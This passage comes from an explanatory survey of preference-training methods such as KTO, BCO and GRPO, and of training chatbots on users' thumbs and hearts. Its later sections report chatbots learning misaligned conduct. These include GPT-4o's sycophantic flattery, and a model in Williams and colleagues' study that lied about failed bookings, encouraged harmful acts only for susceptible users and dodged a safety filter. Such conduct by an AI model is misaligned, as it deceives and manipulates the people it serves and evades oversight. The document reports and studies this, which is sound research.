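The preprint reports that on the Anthropic-HH comparisons, KTO improved the models' win rates by only about half as much as DPO did. Plain cross-entropy also did worse than DPO. Adding the shift clearly improved cross-entropy's results for both models on both comparison datasets, and it then beat DPO in two of the four cases. Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, which may have held KTO back.

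In the most direct test of the reweighting, Jung and colleagues took good responses to prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and bad responses to prompts from FLAN, a collection of more conventional language tasks. They kept both responses to a prompt for part of the data, and varied the size of that part. When it was a quarter, KTO and BCO without reweighting both left StableLM worse at FLAN tasks than it had been before training, while BCO with reweighting made it better. Confusing subject with quality can therefore do damage, at least when the good and bad labels are as cleanly divided as they were here.

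In a more realistic test, they took GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses from UltraFeedback and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Chat prompts then had roughly balanced labels, while FLAN tasks and factual questions had mostly thumbs-down. After training, GPT-4 compared StableLM's answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo's:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 12.2% |
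| With the shift | 13.8% |
| With reweighting | 14.8% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.2% |

Each technique adds a point or two. With one regression in the prompt classifier instead of eight, the full method reached only 14.6%, so much of the gain depends on accurate weights. The gain can also depend on which labels are weighted. When Jung and colleagues weighted the good responses instead of the bad ones, they got their best result on responses from Llama-2-7b-chat, but a worse result than with no reweighting on responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

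### Labels on reasoning steps and functions

KTO and BCO give one label to a whole response. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, added a label for each step of a mathematical solution. For step $s_h$, they calculate a log-ratio from that step's tokens alone,

$$r_\theta(x, s_h) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_h \mid x, s_{<h})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_h \mid x, s_{<h})},$$

and put it through the KTO loss with a reference point of its own. The total loss is this step loss plus the ordinary KTO loss for the final answer. A wrong solution can thus have its sound steps made more likely and its mistake less likely. A step is also much shorter than a solution, so its log-ratio takes longer to reach the flat part of KTO's curve, where labels stop having an effect.

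A program checked the final answers, and another language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, judged the steps with access to a correct solution. In each round of training, the model being trained wrote eight solutions to every problem. Lin and colleagues dropped problems it solved every time and, for problems it failed every time, added the reference solution as a good example.

After three rounds of Step-KTO, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 63.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, up from 53.4% at the start. KTO without step labels reached 60.6%. The 13-problem difference between the two methods could be due to chance, though Step-KTO was also ahead on this test with both of the larger models that Lin and colleagues tried.

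Most of the improvement in the reasoning came from labels on the final answer, not from the step labels. At the start, 27.3% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained a faulty step, according to a third language model. KTO alone reduced this to 21.1%, and Step-KTO reduced it to 19.9%.

A weakness of this approach is that a language model supplies the step labels. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* avoids this for computer programs by treating each function, a named block of code that does one job, as a step. A strong model first splits a correct program into functions and writes tests for each. The model being trained then fills in its own code for each function. To label each of these versions, the researchers put it into the correct program in place of the original and run that function's tests, so faults elsewhere in the model's program can't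 affect the result.

To check that the labels point to the real faults, they took failed programs and replaced the functions labelled bad with correct ones. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of functions at random repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled good repaired 1.2%.

The gains from training were small. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 10.0% of the problems before training, 11.6% after ordinary KTO and 12.7% after training with function labels. Function labels beat ordinary KTO on this test in each of three repeated runs. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the function labels from cases where the two kinds of label disagreed, such as a program that passed its own tests but contained a function that failed.

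They also tried a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, as the judge. It agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the functions that failed but on only 52.2% of those that passed, so it marked almost half of the working functions as bad. Its overall agreement of 73.2% didn't show this imbalance. A model trained on its labels did worse. The judge in Step-KTO may not have made the same mistake, since mathematics is a different task and that judge had a reference solution, but this result is a reason to check a judge's errors on good steps and bad steps separately.

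### Models without exact probabilities

KTO, BCO and DPO all need the probability of a response, which is hard to calculate for a *diffusion language model*. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order rather than from left to right. Calculating the exact probability of the finished text would mean adding up the probabilities of far too many possible orders.

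Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replace this probability with an estimate. They hide a random selection of a response's tokens and have the model predict them from the rest. If they hide 5 of 20 tokens, they add up the logarithms of the five probabilities and multiply the sum by 4. On average, the result is no higher than the true log-probability of the whole response. They hide the same tokens for the trained model and the reference model, so that some of the random error cancels, and use the difference between the two results as the log-ratio in KTO. The difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, so this log-ratio could be too high or too low.

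KTO's usual reference point would have needed extra estimates for mismatched responses. Jindal and colleagues instead used the average log-ratio of the labelled responses in the batch, which needs no extra computation. If half of those responses are good and half bad, this average is the midpoint that BCO uses. In three settings, the trained model's win rate against the original was 5 to 9 percentage points higher with this reference point than without one.

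The trained model's best win rates were 65.9% on one dataset and 62.3% on another, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and ties counted as half. The training method does not need paired responses, but the labels for the second dataset came from splitting paired comparisons, as in most tests of KTO. In further tests on the first dataset, removing good responses hurt performance much more than removing bad ones. Jindal and colleagues compare this to the greater sensitivity to gains that Ethayarajh and colleagues had reported for KTO.

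### Labels that nobody gave

Some developers have no labels but can infer them. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write like a particular person by treating everything that person had written as good and a sample of other people's texts as bad.

The trouble is that other people's texts are not bad. An abstract by another scientist is still a competent abstract, and a model that learns to avoid it may also learn to avoid clear summaries and correct grammar. Ma and colleagues borrowed a correction from *positive-unlabelled learning*, a branch of statistics for data in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be either. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the other people's texts is just what the target user might have written. Then the average loss on these texts is a mixture, and the loss on the part that really differs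 is

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}^-_{\text{others}} - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}^-_{\text{own}}}{1 - \alpha},$$

where $\mathcal{L}^-$ is BCO's loss for a response labelled bad. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.9 on other people's texts and would be 1.2 on the user's own, then the corrected loss is $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.5 = 0.6$. The total loss is this figure plus BCO's ordinary loss for the user's own texts as good responses.

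The subtracted term could fall without limit as the user's own texts became more likely, like the reversed loss for bad examples. Ma and colleagues therefore replace the corrected loss with zero whenever it would be negative. They estimate $\alpha$ beforehand from how similar the users' texts are.

They measured success by ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a generated text shares with the user's actual text. For scientific abstracts, the corrected method scored 0.398. BCO scored 0.373 and KTO 0.370, both below the 0.378 that the model reached by imitating the user's own texts alone. The order was the same on the four other tasks. Training on uncorrected bad labels can thus be worse than training without bad labels, at least when a bad label means only that somebody else wrote the text. The corrected method needs other people's writing, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy problem.

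A developer with a few comparisons and a large stock of unlabelled responses could produce *pseudo-labels* in another way, by training a reward model on the comparisons and counting every response that scored above some cut-off as good. The obvious cut-off, halfway between the average scores of winners and losers, has the same weakness as BCO's shift, because comparisons only determine the differences between rewards for the same prompt, and all of a prompt's rewards can move up or down together. With rewards of 1 and −1 for the cooking question and 7 and 5 for the programming question, the cut-off would be 3. Both cooking answers would be labelled bad and both programming answers good, so the labels would depend only on the prompt.

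### Several answers to the same prompt

When a computer program can check the answers, the developer doesn't have to accept one label per prompt. The model can write several answers to the same problem, and the program can mark each one 1 or 0. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses such a group to set its standard of comparison:

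1. The current model writes a group of answers to one prompt, for example eight.
2. The program gives answer $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the advantage $A_i = (R_i - \bar{R})/s$.
4. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on the size of the change, as in PPO.

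If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answers get an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$ and the wrong ones get $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. In general, when a share $p$ of the group is right, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
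|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

A right answer to a hard problem therefore counts for much more than a right answer to an easy one. KTO and BCO can't make this distinction from a single label, which doesn't indicate how hard the prompt was.

The group baseline in effect turns the labels into comparisons. Write $g_i$ for the direction that makes answer $i$ more likely. If the group has $n$ answers, the sum of all the updates is

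$$\sum_i A_i\, g_i = \frac{1}{n\,s} \sum_{\substack{i \text{ right} \\ j \text{ wrong}}} (g_i - g_j).$$

This is the same update as comparing every right answer with every wrong one, raising the right one and lowering the wrong one. Two right answers and six wrong ones make twelve pairs, each with a weight of $1/(8 \times 0.433) = 0.29$. A right answer appears in six pairs, so its total weight is $6 \times 0.29 = 1.73$.

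If all eight answers get the same mark, there are no pairs and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often when a model is very good or very bad at a task. If the model solves a problem half the time, all eight answers get the same mark in fewer than 1% of groups. That rises to 43% of groups at a success rate of 90%, and to 92% at a success rate of 99%. Lin and colleagues dropped problems with eight correct solutions, so their method learned nothing from those either. It could still learn from a problem with eight failures, because they added the reference solution.

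The baseline also ignores whether an answer is acceptable at all, which is the main information a binary label gives and a comparison doesn't. If all eight answers were bad, KTO would make all of them less likely. Whether that is better depends on what the model would write instead, which the labels don't show.

This method suits labels from people less well than labels from a program. Somebody would have to read and mark eight answers to each prompt, while a chatbot's user usually sees one. If a different person marked each answer, a strict rater and a lenient one could label two equally good answers differently, and the baseline would not remove that difference. A single mistaken label can also do a lot of harm. If all eight answers are good and seven get a thumbs-up, but the eighth gets an accidental thumbs-down, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the model as strongly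 as any advantage in the table.

With one label per prompt, a developer can't measure the average reward for each prompt, but a small network could estimate from the prompt alone how likely a thumbs-up is, and training would subtract that estimate from the reward. BCO's prompt classifier already makes this estimate. In the earlier example, 80% of the labels on writing were good, so a thumbs-up would count as $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ and a thumbs-down as $-0.8$. For code, a thumbs-up would count as 0.8 and a thumbs-down as $-0.2$.

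With a predicted baseline, a bad label counts four times as much as a good one for writing and a quarter as much for code, the same ratios as under BCO. But BCO gives the writing prompts four times the total weight of the code prompts, while a predicted baseline gives both subjects the same total. A predicted baseline would correct for difficulty without giving less weight to the task the chatbot does worst, as long as the network's estimates for new prompts were accurate.

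## 2024 to 2026: thumbs from users of deployed chatbots

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO, and Jung and colleagues designed BCO, for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that chatbot users give for free, but both teams tested their methods mostly on labels made from comparisons or ratings. Paid raters follow written instructions and label every answer they receive, while users rarely click, do so for their own reasons, and are often judging an answer that affects their lives.

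### Few users click, and not at random

Companies seldom publish how often users rate chatbot replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports a rate from Google, where programmers could rate each reply from an internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, a random sample of 372 regular users sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of replies get one.

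Nam and colleagues think people have little reason to interrupt their work to click a thumb. Some people also don't know they can. In a survey of 526 people in *Constraining Participation* (2024), not knowing made up about a third of the reasons for not giving feedback.

People react in writing far more often than they click a thumb. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found written feedback in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public collection and 485 of the first 1,000 in another. Little of this written feedback is praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often leave without commenting.

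A chatbot with millions of users can collect plenty of thumbs even at these rates, but the chance of a click depends on the answer. Suppose 90% of answers satisfy the user, satisfied users click thumbs-up 0.3% of the time, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 3% of the time. Out of 100,000 answers, 270 get a thumbs-up and 300 get a thumbs-down. The click rate is then 0.57%, close to Google's, and more than half the labels are bad even though only 10% of the answers left the user dissatisfied. The lack of a click is hardly evidence of satisfaction, since 90.2% of the users who didn't click were satisfied, compared with 90% of all users.

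KTO's class weights could correct for this if it were the same for every topic, but Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. BCO's reweighting of prompts can correct for differences between topics, but not between people who click and those who don't.

The clearest measurement of such differences comes from *MoodBar* (2014), which studied a feedback tool for new Wikipedia editors. Those who used it were more productive than other newcomers, even if nobody replied to their feedback, so the feedback itself probably didn't cause the difference. New editors were about 14 times as likely to send their first feedback on the first day as on the tenth. If chatbot users behave similarly, keen users and beginners give a disproportionate share of the thumbs.

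### Random errors and systematic bias

Users don't give a reason with a thumb, so a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer can be as ambiguous as the ratings of translations by eBay shoppers, who may have been rating the products. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model read users' written complaints and decide whether each would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The model judged that 47.9% would. A complaint that wouldn't might come from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then objected that it wasn't vegan. A human checker accepted 86% of a sample of the model's decisions. If thumbs-down are like written complaints, about half of them may count against answers that would suit most people.

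Users also make mistakes. Nam and colleagues note that a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that contains a subtle error.

More data averages out some of these errors, but not those that many users make in the same direction. If one person in twenty wants a vegan recipe, ratings from the other nineteen will still show that the usual one is fine. But suppose one answer points out a flaw in the user's business plan and another praises the plan. The first serves users better, but 70% of those who click give it a thumbs-up, compared with 75% for the praise. The praise has about a 67% chance of getting the higher approval rate with 50 clicks on each answer, and over 99% with 1,000, so more data makes the learner more likely to favor the worse answer.

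KTO's resistance to mistaken labels doesn't help here, because most of the other labels agree with the mistaken ones.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of this kind of bias in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy or wrote all of the user's messages to a romantic partner. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations studied. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

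A few users had sent messages the chatbot wrote and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumb given when the message appeared would not have recorded that regret. The finding is only a correlation, and Sharma and colleagues accept that it may partly reflect a real wish to defer to the chatbot. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it too sometimes preferred the more disempowering one.

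Other users praise answers that the developer doesn't want. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average in two collections of conversations. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for not refusing improper requests. Some did so to encourage it to go further, much like the malicious users BlenderBot 3's developers had expected.

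### The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version's responses were *sycophantic*, meaning that they were geared too much towards pleasing users. They flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

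OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with a weighted mix of reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said this signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

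Besides the thumbs, the update included more recent data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information about the user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

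The episode is good evidence that thumbs can contribute to sycophancy in a real product. It does not show how much they contributed in this case, because OpenAI did not publish the weight of the thumbs signal or the results of training without it.

The company's tests before the release failed in different ways:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
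- **Tests with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI's user tests rely on measures such as thumbs, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Thumbs were therefore used in both training and testing, so a bias in them could make a worse model look better. If the test of this update included side-by-side comparisons, those didn't clearly show a problem either. Users can favor the more flattering answer in those comparisons too.

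OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests looked good, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta ran a controlled test of training on users' reactions. Han and colleagues first trained a reward model, an ordinary classifier, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They used a million replies, 10% of them with hearts, and labeled every reply without a heart as 0. Many of the replies labeled 0 must have been good ones that users didn't mark.

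The classifier could still predict which models users would react to more warmly, despite its very sparse labels. The researchers had it score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which had trained on hearts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts from users.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used one reward for helpfulness and another for safety, both based on comparisons by paid experts, and two of them also used the heart classifier. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts:

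| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms, since a 28% increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The interval may be too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can send many.

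Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data. Training on hearts apparently taught the model to say goodbye. In one conversation with the version that weighted hearts most heavily, the user typed gibberish and the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Collecting more hearts wouldn't have prevented the farewells, because users really did give hearts to farewells more often than to other replies.

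The classifier also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom reward them. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct this. The classifier was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

The experiment shows that training on users' reactions can increase those reactions in a live product. The test measured the same signal the model was trained to increase, so it does not establish that the chatbot became better overall. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone.

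Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. The odds that a person was still active in the second week were 8% higher for each increase of ten percentage points in the share of first-day replies that got a heart, and 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up. But people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, so the correlation doesn't show that training for hearts keeps users.

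### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

OpenAI and Meta reported changes in their chatbots' general behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked whether a model could learn to treat a small group of users badly while behaving well with everyone else. Language models played all the users in their experiments and rated the chatbot's answers.

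The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, the researchers collected the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings, and KTO trained the chatbot on them. The next round used the new version. The researchers created four kinds of situation in which a harmful answer could earn a better rating:

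| Situation | What earned better ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not mentioning the error | To say that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
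| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's views | To agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds when every user rewarded them. For the first situation, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. A language model wrote a background for each user, implying that the person was either susceptible (gullible or dependent on the chatbot) or independent. Independent users gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the text didn't state that the susceptible users were gullible.

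KTO tends to follow the majority of a response's labels, which helps to explain why a small group of users is enough. If the model can recognise susceptible users from the conversation, how it answers them depends mainly on the share of good labels among those users, and the other 98% have little influence. Making the group smaller mainly reduces the number of examples. If 2% of a real chatbot's users were susceptible and 0.6% of the answers they received got a thumb, 100,000 answers across all users would yield only 12 such labels, but 100 million would yield 12,000.

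The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix in standard safety data, with each comparison split into one response labelled good and one labelled bad. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set.

The second was to have GPT-4o mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale, and using the removed answers as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The filter was worse at detecting this kind of harm.

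Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the changes. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. Adding safety data improved the scores but removed little of the harm.

Williams and colleagues also found similar behaviour in early tests with a training method other than KTO, and in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

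The experiment's weakness is that the researchers decided which simulated users would reward harm. They say the scenario in which users try something harmful and enjoy it is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it. The researchers argue that this number matters less than it seems, since a very small group is enough to produce the effect. They didn't test real users because repeated training and deployment would have been expensive and could have been unethical.

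### KTO on feedback from real users

Liu and colleagues trained models with KTO on feedback from real conversations, though the feedback was written, not clicked. GPT-4o mini labelled each user message as positive, negative or not feedback, and the labels applied to the chatbot's previous reply. The conversations came from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat, a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. GPT-4 then scored the trained models on short questions (MT-Bench) and harder ones (WildBench), where scores can be negative:

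| Model and test | Before | KTO, LMSYS feedback | KTO, WildChat feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.15 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.08 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.0 | −18.8 | 11.7 |

KTO helped Mistral, especially with feedback from WildChat, but it did not improve Vicuna on the short questions and made it worse on the harder ones. Labeling errors may partly explain the poor results. On fully annotated conversations, GPT-4o mini chose the same category as human annotators, out of three, only 55% of the time, so many of the labels were probably wrong.

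The scoring could also hide improvements. Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into good answers and had models revise them with and without simulated user feedback. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, a stronger language model acting as judge preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one.

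With complaints from real users, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. These figures are less reliable, because a language model judged whether each problem was fixed and its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's. The revisions also used the content of the complaints, whereas a thumbs-down would have shown only that the user was unhappy.
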